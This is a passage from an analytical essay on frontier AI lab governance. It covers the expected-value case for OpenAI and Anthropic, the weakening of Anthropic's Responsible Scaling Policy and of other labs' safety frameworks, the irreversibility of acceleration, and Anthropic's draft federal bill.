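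Others think OpenAI started out as a good project and became a harmful one at a date we can identify. This requires B to be larger than A, and some particular change to have made the expected value negative. Using the earlier figures (A = 2, B = 6, D = 1), suppose that q was 0.7 at the founding, 0.5 after the Microsoft deal and 0.4 after the board crisis. The expected value then falls from +1.9 to +0.5 to −0.2, so OpenAI becomes harmful in November 2023, although two thirds of the decline happened in 2019. If the Microsoft deal also raised A from 2 to 3, the expected value was already −0.5 in 2019. And if the crisis only revealed how little power the board had, OpenAI became harmful before anybody could have known it. The record supports the claim that q fell more than once much better than it supports any one date for when OpenAI became harmful.

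The third possibility is that OpenAI still does more good than harm. This could be true if much of B lies ahead and the remaining safeguards hold when they are needed. Kolter's two delays support this view, but the decision to resume testing on 7 July counts against it. It could also be true, whether or not the safeguards hold, if a more careless company would otherwise be in OpenAI's place. D would then be negative, and OpenAI would lower the risk even after breaking its promises. Pusateri's point that every major lab has the same problem doesn't show that OpenAI's replacement would be more careless. If its rivals are about as careless as it is, replacing it with one of them would make little difference to the risk.

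## What weakened safety frameworks do to the case for a lab

OpenAI's broken promises were mostly about who controls the company and what investors can earn from it. Anthropic's best-known retreat was from its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. From September 2023 the policy included a commitment to pause, and many people who worried about AI accepted Anthropic's work at the frontier partly because of that commitment. Anthropic removed it in February 2026.

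Critics can argue that people backed Anthropic because it had promised to pause, and that this promise accounted for much of B, the good the lab does by keeping its word. They can add that Anthropic has now withdrawn the promise, so the case for backing the lab is weaker than it seemed. Whether the argument works depends on what Anthropic promised and when.

### From a promise to pause to a promise to consider it

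Version 1.0 of the policy set out a series of AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, each with its own safeguards against the misuse and theft of a model. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build more capable models but couldn't yet supply the safeguards they needed. It made a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor whose recklessness was about to cause a global catastrophe, according to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. (Both work on AI policy at GovAI, a research organisation.)

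Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still began by describing "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. But Anthropic had widened the exception to that commitment. If another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards. It would then have to admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate.

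Zhu found a second, unannounced change in version 2.0. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready, Anthropic now promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", and could use quicker or simpler measures that gave the same assurance. It still promised to pause training in a narrower case, when a model in training matched one that needed ASL-3 security and that security was not yet in place.

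Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the opening commitment but removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic made this change in the same month that it first applied ASL-3 safeguards. It argued that theft by insiders added little to the risks in question.

Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite. Holden Karnofsky, the former OpenAI director who had objected to the company's 2019 restructuring, led the work. The table compares Version 3.0 with the previous version.

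| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | No training or release, unless a competitor goes ahead without equivalent safeguards | Delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if it falls short of competitors who all have strong safety measures |
| ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Kept |
| Security against theft by states | Required at higher levels of capability | Recommended for the whole industry |
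| AI that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Anthropic must show that it has made the risks acceptable | No duty at this level; a similar recommendation to the industry at a higher one |
| Reporting | Reports on each model's capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months, which also cover some models used only inside the company |
| Future safety work | Required standards, largely undefined above ASL-3 | A public Roadmap of goals that are not binding |
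| Matching competitors | No such promise | A significant effort to match any better safeguard that costs about the same |

Anthropic also kept an officer responsible for the policy, a confidential channel for staff to report violations, and a yearly outside check on whether it follows its procedures. If it justifies going ahead mainly by the risks that other companies' models already pose, it needs approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect its mission.

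Anthropic has revised the policy four times since then without restoring the commitment. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, retains an earlier revision's statement that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in cases where it has not promised to. The revisions also gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.

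Two other changes in version 3.4 loosened the policy. Anthropic now has to show fully unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance. It also redefined the threshold for AI that automates AI research, which triggers both the promise to delay and the duty to get an outside review. Anthropic says that AI tools which only keep the overall pace of research steady would not count as dramatic acceleration, even if they did so much of the research that progress would slow sharply without them.

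### Why Anthropic changed it

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. Anthropic argued in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen.

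Anthropic (2026) gave two more reasons in its announcement. First, its tests could no longer establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high either. Second, a company acting alone couldn't meet the strictest security standards.

Karnofsky adds that the old policy created a bad incentive, because a company that must pause once its model crosses a threshold has a motive to conclude that the model has not crossed it. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for doing an entry-level researcher's job. It admitted that reaching the threshold was becoming hard to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Despite this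 finding, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

The dates fit two accounts. A defender can say that Anthropic removed a temptation to fudge the next assessment, while a critic can say that it removed a constraint shortly before the constraint would have started to hold the company back.

### The other labs did much the same

Zhu's data show that Anthropic's revisions were fairly typical. Zhu collected the public versions of 12 developers' frameworks. Seven of the developers had issued at least two versions, which gave Zhu 12 pairs of successive versions to compare. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what a commitment covered, when it applied, who had to act, how firmly it bound the company, what the company would disclose, or what followed from a test result. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or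 moved it out of the framework's binding text. The companies also added 173 new commitments.

Zhu then asked whether someone reading only the company's own account of a revision could tell that a particular commitment had changed, and in which direction. For 252 of 392 changes (64%), they could not. If it is enough for the account to mention the general area, the share falls to 30%. Both figures come from the eight pairs for which the company published an account. xAI published none for any of its four revisions.

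| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Not identifiable (strict reading) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |

OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models before release. The next version of its safety framework kept only an optional clause on outside testing, and OpenAI did not include this among the 12 changes it listed. Google DeepMind had defined one danger threshold partly through the example of AI that doubled the 2020–2024 rate of progress. It replaced this with a substantial acceleration over "historical rates" and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

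These numbers have several weaknesses. Anthropic's own AI model, Claude, did the first round of coding, and other runs and versions of Claude did the reliability checks. Zhu reviewed the disputed cases, but no other person coded anything independently. The models often disagreed about whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change, and the gap between 64% and 30% depends on that distinction. Zhu also counted a change as a weakening if it made a commitment stricter in one way and looser in another. Without those mixed cases, the share of weakenings falls from 75% to 70%.

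Weakenings were harder to spot than strengthenings on the strict reading (70% against 52%), but the gap almost disappeared on the looser reading. Zhu doesn't conclude whether anyone meant to hide anything.

The content of some changes matters more than their number. OpenAI and Google DeepMind now have clauses about competitors, as Anthropic has had since 2024. OpenAI's lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable ones, and Google DeepMind's lets it consider how much risk its model adds to the risk competitors' models already pose. When every leading company makes its caution depend on the others, one careless company can release all of them from their promises.

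These are all changes of wording. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure what companies did about an earlier set of promises, the eight voluntary commitments that the White House began collecting from AI companies in 2023. They scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was just over half, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. The companies averaged 17% on protecting their models from theft, and 11 of them scored zero. A company can do the work without disclosing it, particularly on security, so a low score may reflect secrecy rather than a broken promise. A lab can also score well on a general checklist, as OpenAI did, while abandoning promises that mattered more to its early supporters.

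### Did anyone rely on the promise?

The people who founded or funded Anthropic in 2021 could not have relied on a policy from 2023. Its removal therefore doesn't change the verdict on their decision given what they knew then, although it matters to how that decision turned out. Those who could have relied on the policy joined, funded or defended the company between September 2023 and February 2026.

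Much of the evidence about weakened safety frameworks appears in thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Oliver Habryka, a critic of the AI labs, says he asked Anthropic employees about an earlier assurance, never made official, that the company would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities. He says they told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company to the mast, as Ulysses had his crew bind him. Ruben Bloom recalls hearing the earlier assurance from staff in 2022, and then hearing about the policy instead once Anthropic's models reached the frontier.

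In a public exchange, a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher there, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Hubinger now says that he was describing where the lines were, not promising that they would never move. That reading is possible, but few people who saw the exchange would have thought the lines were provisional.

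Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new version, gives the most useful testimony. He concedes that much of the original text, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were. He calls this poor judgement and includes himself in the criticism. He also accepts that the policy played some role in recruiting people who cared about safety, though he thinks the talk of not pushing the frontier played a larger role.

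Karnofsky has asked who promised what, and who changed their plans because of it, and says he has seen few specifics. Thezvi reports that even Habryka regards Karnofsky's own statements as consistent over the years. Karnofsky has a point about numbers, because nobody has counted the people who took a job or gave money because of the promise. But Williams and Freund, who broadly accept Anthropic's reasons for the change, also think Anthropic gave the impression that the commitment was binding and failed to correct it. The claim that Anthropic's staff encouraged people to rely on the promise is well supported, but there isn't good evidence that many people did.

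Whether it was reasonable to rely on Anthropic's safety policy depends partly on when someone did so. It was clear from the start that Anthropic could revise the policy. From October 2024, readers could also see that Anthropic might no longer be bound by its strictest promises if competitors were careless. A researcher who joined in late 2023 had much less warning, and a newcomer could reasonably give some weight to a senior employee's assurance.

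### What the promise was worth

Anthropic's commitment to pause could do good in two ways. The company might pause, which would hold back a dangerous model and alert governments. Or the threat of a pause might push it to get its safeguards ready in time.

Few people close to the subject seem to have counted on a voluntary pause. Even before Anthropic rewrote its safety framework, Williams and Freund thought it was unlikely to pause. Karnofsky has said that a substantial voluntary pause was never one of his main aims for such policies. Hubinger, however, saw a substantial chance that the commitments would one day force Anthropic to pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on this, which thezvi found at about 0% after the rewrite. By then, removing the commitments had largely settled the question, so that figure is weak evidence of what people should have expected in 2023.

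The policy did put pressure on Anthropic, which says it pushed the company to develop better filters for dangerous questions about biology and chemistry and to put ASL-3 safeguards in place by May 2025. Within months of the first version, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks, and lawmakers later drew on the idea. Changing the policy cannot undo these benefits, so they still count in Anthropic's favour. But the company has given up the pressure that the old promise would have exerted at higher levels of capability.

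The Roadmap is supposed to replace that pressure. By April 2026 Anthropic had met two of its goals, including starting ambitious security research projects. In October it completed an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards, almost three months ahead of schedule, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). That is a good start, though Anthropic sets these goals itself and judges whether it has met them. Thezvi doubts that missing an aspiration will ever embarrass a company as much as breaking a commitment. Karnofsky answers that goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable, and that a requirement a company cannot meet will not make it work harder.

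### What changed in practice

Anthropic's defenders can question how much it withdrew, since the old promise already had an exception for careless competitors and the new policy still has a promise to delay. Williams and Freund say the starting point changed. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors had weaker ones, whereas it now begins with weaker safeguards and promises stronger ones only if competitors have them or it is clearly ahead.

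Versions 2 and 3 of Anthropic's policy both let it follow a competitor that is already racing ahead without safeguards. They differ most when Anthropic is slightly ahead. Under version 2, it had to hold back until somebody else passed the threshold or was about to. Under version 3, it can go first unless it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. Thezvi thought Anthropic was arguably in the lead when he wrote in spring 2026, so the difference may well matter.

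Anthropic's conduct since February has been better than its critics predicted. In November 2026 it delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks, moved technical staff to safety and security work, and introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model for AI research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the delays as costly.

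Thezvi had promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic paused for an extended period at a significant cost. A six-week delay probably falls short of that, and Anthropic said it was acting as a precaution, not because it had found a danger. The delay counts against the view that Anthropic will never slow down for safety, but it doesn't show what the company would do if its safeguards failed and a rival was close behind, which is the situation the pause commitment was meant to cover.

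Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", but that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei does not explain how he would find this out. The new assurance also resembles the informal ones Anthropic's staff gave in 2022, since it includes no test and nobody outside the company can enforce it.

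In a different criticism, Williams and Freund argued that if the real obstacle is collective action, Anthropic should campaign harder for laws that bind everybody. Amodei partly answered this in his November essay, which proposes such laws, including limits on how fast AI can improve itself. Anthropic also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by mid-January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

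### Did B fall, or was it never that large?

Removing the commitment can mean two different things for the lab's value. Take the earlier figures, with A at 2, D at 1 and q at 0.7, and suppose that the promise to pause was worth 4 of B's 6 units and that the Risk Reports and the Roadmap are worth 1 unit.

If the pause was worth 4, B fell from 6 to 3 when Anthropic replaced the pause. That would lower the lab's expected value from +1.9 to −0.2, turning a project worth backing into a slightly harmful one.

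Now suppose that careless competitors would have triggered the exception nine times out of ten. Anthropic could then have kept its promise and still almost never paused, so the pause was worth only 0.4 and B was already 2.4 before the rewrite. The expected value was then −0.6, and the rewrite raised it to −0.2 because the new reports were worth more than the old promise. People who hold these two views can agree about Anthropic's expected value today and still disagree about whether the rewrite raised or lowered it.

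Karnofsky's defence is closer to the second view. If the pause was never likely, the rewrite did little damage, but the lab was also never worth as much as its supporters thought. A defender cannot use the promise to justify backing Anthropic in 2023 and then dismiss it as unrealistic in 2026. The same reasoning limits what some critics can claim. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, says he never had the faintest confidence in the policy. He can fairly claim to have predicted its failure, but his view also implies that Anthropic lost almost nothing of value when it dropped the promise.

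The problem may also be that q, the chance that Anthropic would keep the promise, was always low because its board could rewrite it. The promise could still have been worth a great deal if kept. If q was low, the removal is also evidence about Anthropic's other promises. Habryka thinks Anthropic was right to abandon an unworkable policy and that people should still hold it to account for having made the promise. Thezvi credits it with announcing the change openly and in advance, but says it should now describe what it intends to do and stop using the word "commitment".

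The evidence supports a position between the two views of B. The pause itself was probably worth less than Anthropic's staff implied, since the company had given itself a way out by October 2024. But the pressure it created had some value, as Anthropic's own account of the ASL-3 work best shows. So B fell, but by less than the full value of a guaranteed pause.

A person who joined in 2023 and allowed for a 30% chance that Anthropic would not keep its promises had already accounted for the risk that has now come true, so their decision may have been sound. Somebody deciding whether to back Anthropic now can't give the old promise any weight. With B at 3, the lab is worth backing only if the chance that it keeps its remaining promises is above 75%, compared with a threshold of 43% when B was 6.

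## Acceleration cannot be recalled, commitments can

Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment by publishing a new version of its policy, but it cannot similarly undo whatever it has added to the speed of AI development. This difference is the basis of a general argument against safety-motivated labs. A lab speeds up the field from its early years by hiring, publishing and releasing products. Its most valuable safety promises take effect much later, and it can usually cancel them without anyone else's consent. A lab that drifts before then will have sped up AI development without delivering the safety benefits it promised.

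The model already includes half of this argument, since it subtracts A in full whether or not the lab keeps its promises. The argument's strength depends on how long acceleration lasts and how easily the safety benefits can disappear.

### How acceleration gets locked in

A lab can't take back a method it has published. ChatGPT was built partly with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers that people would rate highly. Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026, worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 as a first step towards harder safety problems. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) recalls that the first project was surprisingly successful and that the team published it. OpenAI later became more secretive, which could protect its newer methods, but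 RLHF was already public.

Researchers also take their skills with them when they leave. Geoffrey Irving started the OpenAI team that applied RLHF to language models, then moved to DeepMind. Oliver Habryka, commenting on Christiano's post, said that before ChatGPT the only other capabilities-focused lab to have set up its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which had many of the same people. Brian Merchant notes in a report for the AI Now Institute that former OpenAI employees also founded the search company Perplexity. Staff who leave can also help safety. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to return to theoretical research.

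Capital is hard to move once spent. Microsoft provided OpenAI with $10 billion in funds and computing power. The OECD calls investment "dedicated" when it buys equipment with one specific use that the owner can't readily convert, such as a fishing fleet. A data centre full of AI chips is similar. If the lab that ordered it closes, the owner still has to recover the cost, and the obvious way is to rent it to another AI developer.

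Rivals' responses may be the hardest part to reverse. Merchant describes OpenAI as the company that most new AI firms are reacting to, emulating or feeding off, and those firms won't stop if OpenAI does. Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, made a similar point about the company in a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin. He said that if Anthropic slowed down, many competitors would be delighted, because they would have a better chance of winning and of hiring people who want to be at the frontier. Karnofsky meant this as a reason for Anthropic to stay in the race, but it also implies that a lab that helped start a race can't end it by leaving.

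### How much OpenAI sped up the field

The best evidence is informed guesses, many of them from an argument between Habryka and Christiano soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Habryka thought that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft, and that its effect was like adding about $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities. He attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF.

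Christiano replied that ordinary training on good conversations would have worked about as well. In his view, ChatGPT took off because it was easy to use and because few people had noticed how good language models had become. He thought they would have noticed soon anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. He accepted that someone could reasonably call the release "a really destructive decision", but not that it caused $10 billion of extra investment.

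They then tried to convert the money into time. Habryka guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 would be $200–500 billion, so $10 billion was 2–5% of it. Christiano thought an increase of that size might bring AGI one or two weeks closer, and put the whole effect of releasing ChatGPT at one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He expected the extra money to go more directly into AGI research than most AI spending does, and thought there was a small chance that ChatGPT had affected the race far more. Their central estimates differed by a factor of about five, but both suspected that the arrival of more competitors mattered more than the lost weeks.

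OpenAI's total effect is presumably larger than that of a single release. Habryka thought the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had increased investment more than ChatGPT had. Other people on the same forums made much higher guesses. One estimated that Anthropic had sped up AI by three to five months over nine months of 2023, because each company's new features pushed the other to respond. Another thought that safety-minded staff at OpenAI had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years. Christiano guessed that his own work there had made a difference of a few days. One objection to the higher guesses is that launching a product three months early doesn't necessarily bring dangerous AI three months closer.

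While Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy, it gave OpenAI $30 million, partly in return for a seat on the board for a few years. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in January 2023, he said that faster progress is bad because it leaves less time to prepare, but that this is not "the only consideration". He said OpenAI had also set some important precedents, and guessed that the company that would otherwise have taken its place would have cared less about the risks.

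In the 2025 interview, Karnofsky said that even if everybody who shared his worries stayed away from AI companies, the result would be "a slight slowing down". He would welcome the slowdown in itself but thought the overall effect of their staying away would be bad. He acknowledges that he isn't neutral, because he is married to Anthropic's president and has a large financial stake in the company. We can also infer little from his thought experiment about the years when OpenAI was new. One lab makes little difference today because there are so many others, and some of them may exist because of what OpenAI did earlier.

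### What irreversibility costs

Economists have studied choices like this since the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered decisions such as whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how much people will value it untouched. A developer who waits can still build next year, but nobody can restore the area once it is built on. If people may learn more in the meantime, waiting has extra value, called *quasi-option value*, even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a related idea for irreversible business investments in 1994, and Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, examined how the two are connected.

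With the usual figures (A at 2, B at 6, D at 1 and a 70% chance that the lab keeps its promises), founding the lab now is worth +1.9 on average. Suppose the founder could instead wait two years and first find out whether the promises would hold, perhaps because lawmakers will have decided by then whether to make them binding. She would go ahead only if they would hold, so waiting is worth 70% of +4, or +2.8. The difference of 0.9 comes from avoiding a 30% chance of ending up at −3. The average of +1.9 is accurate, but founding the lab now means giving up the option to wait, which is worth more.

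Waiting usually has a downside too. If the delay reduces B by half a unit, waiting is worth 2.45, still 0.55 more than founding the lab now. If it reduces B by two units, waiting is worth only 1.4 and she should start at once. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes quasi-option value from Dixit and Pindyck's option value. Quasi-option value is what learning adds for somebody who waits, which is 0.9 in each of these cases. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the net gain from waiting, so it falls from 0.9 when delay doesn't reduce B to 0.55 in the first case and zero in the second.

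The value of the lab also depends on who can cancel the arrangement:

| Who can cancel | Expected value |
|---|---|
| A supporter, who can undo everything if the lab drifts | +2.8 |
| Nobody chooses, and the promises fail by chance 30% of the time | +1.9 |
| The lab, which breaks its promises more often when they are worth most | +1.1 |

The last figure comes from the earlier case in which keeping the most valuable promises also cost the lab the most revenue. In all three rows, B averages 6 and the promises hold 70% of the time on average. In practice supporters can't undo acceleration, and the lab decides when to break its promises, so the bottom row is the most realistic.

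The argument for waiting has two weaknesses when applied to AI labs. First, it works only if you learn something by waiting, and a founder who never starts a lab won't learn whether hers would have drifted. A donor can learn more by giving in instalments and watching what the lab does. Second, staying out may be irreversible too, because a newcomer with the $1 billion that OpenAI's first backers pledged would have little chance of reaching the frontier today.

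### Acceleration that fades

The effect of acceleration can shrink over time even if no one reverses it. If others would soon have made the same discovery, a lab brings it forward only by the time they would have needed. Christiano thinks RLHF would probably have been developed without his work, because the OpenAI group that he thinks built ChatGPT would have come up with it or something equally good. Suppose a lab releases a product 12 months early, and the gap between the technology's actual state and where it would otherwise have been halves every two years. After six years, the technology is about six weeks ahead of where it would have been.

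Christiano also argues that holding back a useful technique leads people to underestimate AI for longer, then invest in a rush when they realise their mistake. He would rather that the first training runs for transformative AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because a field that is already spending heavily has less room for a sudden jump. He adds that losing a week in 2018 did little harm, since few people were working on reducing the risks then.

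A lead of a few months could also grow, because an early product attracts money and staff, which bring the next product forward, and AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. Nobody has shown which effect is stronger. A lead seems more likely to fade if it comes from a single technique that several groups were close to finding, and more likely to grow if it comes from a release that brings new companies into the race.

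If half of the harm from acceleration fades, A falls from 2 to 1, and the lab is worth founding if it has more than a 29% chance of keeping its promises, rather than more than 43%. But whether the harm fades depends on what competitors would have done, so the lab can't promise that it will or make it happen.

### Safety gains that last

Some safety benefits are as permanent as acceleration. A lab can't withdraw published safety research any more than it can withdraw RLHF, which was partly safety research. Other companies may keep a practice after the lab abandons it. Williams and Freund report that 11 companies have adopted safety frameworks similar to Anthropic's since 2023. These frameworks became a foundation for SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and the European Union's AI Act.

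Anthropic supported SB 53 in September 2025. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*, the bill required developers of the most capable models to publish their safety policies, disclose risk analyses, report security incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers, with possible fines for violations. Anthropic could not remove these duties on its own, as it could its pause commitment in February 2026.

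The list doesn't include a duty to pause. The requirements that spread from Anthropic's policy into law were mostly the less burdensome ones, such as publishing and reporting. Karnofsky expects this pattern, and wants labs like Anthropic to develop safety measures that are easy enough for competitors to copy. He compares them to the cage-free egg pledges that campaigners funded by Open Philanthropy won from food companies. He thinks companies have kept perhaps half or more of those pledges. Less burdensome measures can do a lot of good, but they don't replace the more demanding promise to pause, which many of Anthropic's supporters cared about most.

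Companies can also follow each other in weakening commitments. Williams and Freund worry that others will treat Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own without adding anything in return. Someone else might have invented safety frameworks if Anthropic hadn't, which would reduce the credit it can claim for them.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

Laws can also be undone, sometimes with help from the company that inspired them. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the bill would override some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Hashim (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among those laws in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety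 first’ approach*.

The draft would have replaced these laws with federal duties to test models, disclose the findings and get independent evaluations. Hashim objects that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Only Congress could have strengthened the rules later.

To block a model, the department would have to convince a federal court of a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Hashim reads another clause in the draft as taking away states' power to halt a model over catastrophic risk. Wiblin thinks this was probably the intention, but points out that the clause wasn't connected to the part of the bill that overrides state law, so states would have kept the power under the draft as written.

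Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft bill's wording on state laws was "not precise enough". He said the company would revise it to make it clearer that states can set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model. In the reply, which thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Cimino said that Anthropic wants Congress to override state safety laws only narrowly, and only in exchange for a very strong federal standard. He also said that the damage thresholds came from California law, and that the draft went further than a public release ban by letting a court stop a lab from using a dangerous model internally.

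Thezvi replied that the draft did not set a very strong standard. Wiblin was also critical, but understood why Anthropic might not want to give the Trump administration wide discretion over AI companies. In June the government had forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Wiblin proposed instead that state attorneys general also be able to petition the court, which would protect the company from a hostile administration without leaving the decision to a single department.

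Anthropic's earlier record on state laws is better than the draft suggests. In May 2025 it lobbied against a federal bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI, according to two people cited in Albergotti's (2025) *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill*. In June 2026 it asked Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal one, according to CNA's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*. Its stated condition has therefore changed little, and the dispute is over whether its own draft met it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading labs had done. But he considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress, and that comparison favors the critics.

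The state laws now look safer than they did in October. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. One of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors has since proposed amending it to preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

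### Narrowing the gap

The episode shows why a law is more durable than a policy. Anthropic could drop its pause commitment alone, but it needed Congress to override SB 53, and critics had time to object. The asymmetry between acceleration and commitments is strongest for burdensome promises that a lab alone controls, especially when its work has drawn in new competitors. It is much weaker for published research, easy practices that other companies have adopted, and legal duties.

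Benefits that survive drift also lower the threshold for founding a lab. If 2 of the 6 units of B are locked in from the start, the threshold falls from 43% to 20%.

A lab can secure more of B by producing safety benefits early and by supporting laws before they become expensive for it. It can also reduce A directly by keeping capability methods private and holding back releases that would provoke rivals, as Anthropic did with the first version of Claude. Donors can pay in instalments, each conditional on what the lab has already delivered. If a promise can only be carried out once AI is more dangerous, the lab can give someone outside its management the power to veto changes to it.

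## Pressures on a lab and the legal structures meant to resist them

Anthropic and OpenAI have each given people outside management some power over the company. Whether this helps depends on what causes a lab to drift from its mission. The cause could be a greedy investor or a dishonest founder, but it could also be a series of sensible decisions by different people, none of whom chose to abandon the mission.

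### Amoral drift

*Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) explains how a company can become less scrupulous than most of its owners. Suppose a founder who cares about pollution sells her company to thousands of small shareholders. Clean methods would earn it $100 and hurt nobody. Dirty methods would earn $50 more but do $60 of damage to other people, so they are worse overall. A shareholder who minds a dollar of damage to others at least as much as losing 84 cents would vote for the clean methods.

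A bidder who cares only about money then offers to buy the company at $120. He will pay that price however many shareholders accept, and if he gets a majority he will force out the rest at $110. Each shareholder knows that her few shares won't decide the result. If the bid succeeds, selling gets her $120 instead of $110, and if it fails, she can buy back at $100 what she sold at $120. So she sells whether or not she expects the bid to succeed, and so does everyone else. The bidder switches to dirty methods and makes $30, even though most shareholders might have voted to stay clean.

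The reverse doesn't happen, because someone who wanted to clean up a dirty company would have to pay $150 for one that would then earn $100. Control therefore tends to pass to whoever gives profit the most weight.

Hart and Zingales acknowledge that American law and modern takeover defences have made such bids very difficult. They think some drift continues because directors wrongly believe they have a duty to maximise the share price. Nobody could buy OpenAI or Anthropic in this way, but a milder version of the asymmetry applies to both. People who care little about the mission can make money by loosening a careful lab's rules, while anyone who tightens them has to pay for it.

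### Money, staff, rivals and governments

Frontier AI is so expensive that a lab has to keep going back to investors. In April 2026 Google committed up to $40 billion more to Anthropic, of which $30 billion depends on milestones, according to Nolan (2026). Google can tie that $30 billion to revenue targets, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Such targets would give managers a reason not to delay a profitable release, even if Google never asked Anthropic to weaken a safeguard, because a delay could put some of the investment at risk. In October thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion in hand. Anthropic can hardly meet those commitments unless its revenue keeps growing.

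Employees and suppliers add to the pressure. Both labs designed their structures to limit shareholders' influence, but they gave many employees and suppliers a large stake in future profits. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls these people "superstakeholders" and considers them a bigger threat to the mission than ordinary shareholders, because the labs depend on scarce talent and on the resources of large technology companies. An employee may have joined for the mission and still believe in it, but she gets richer if the lab drops a costly promise, and she will hear good arguments for dropping it.

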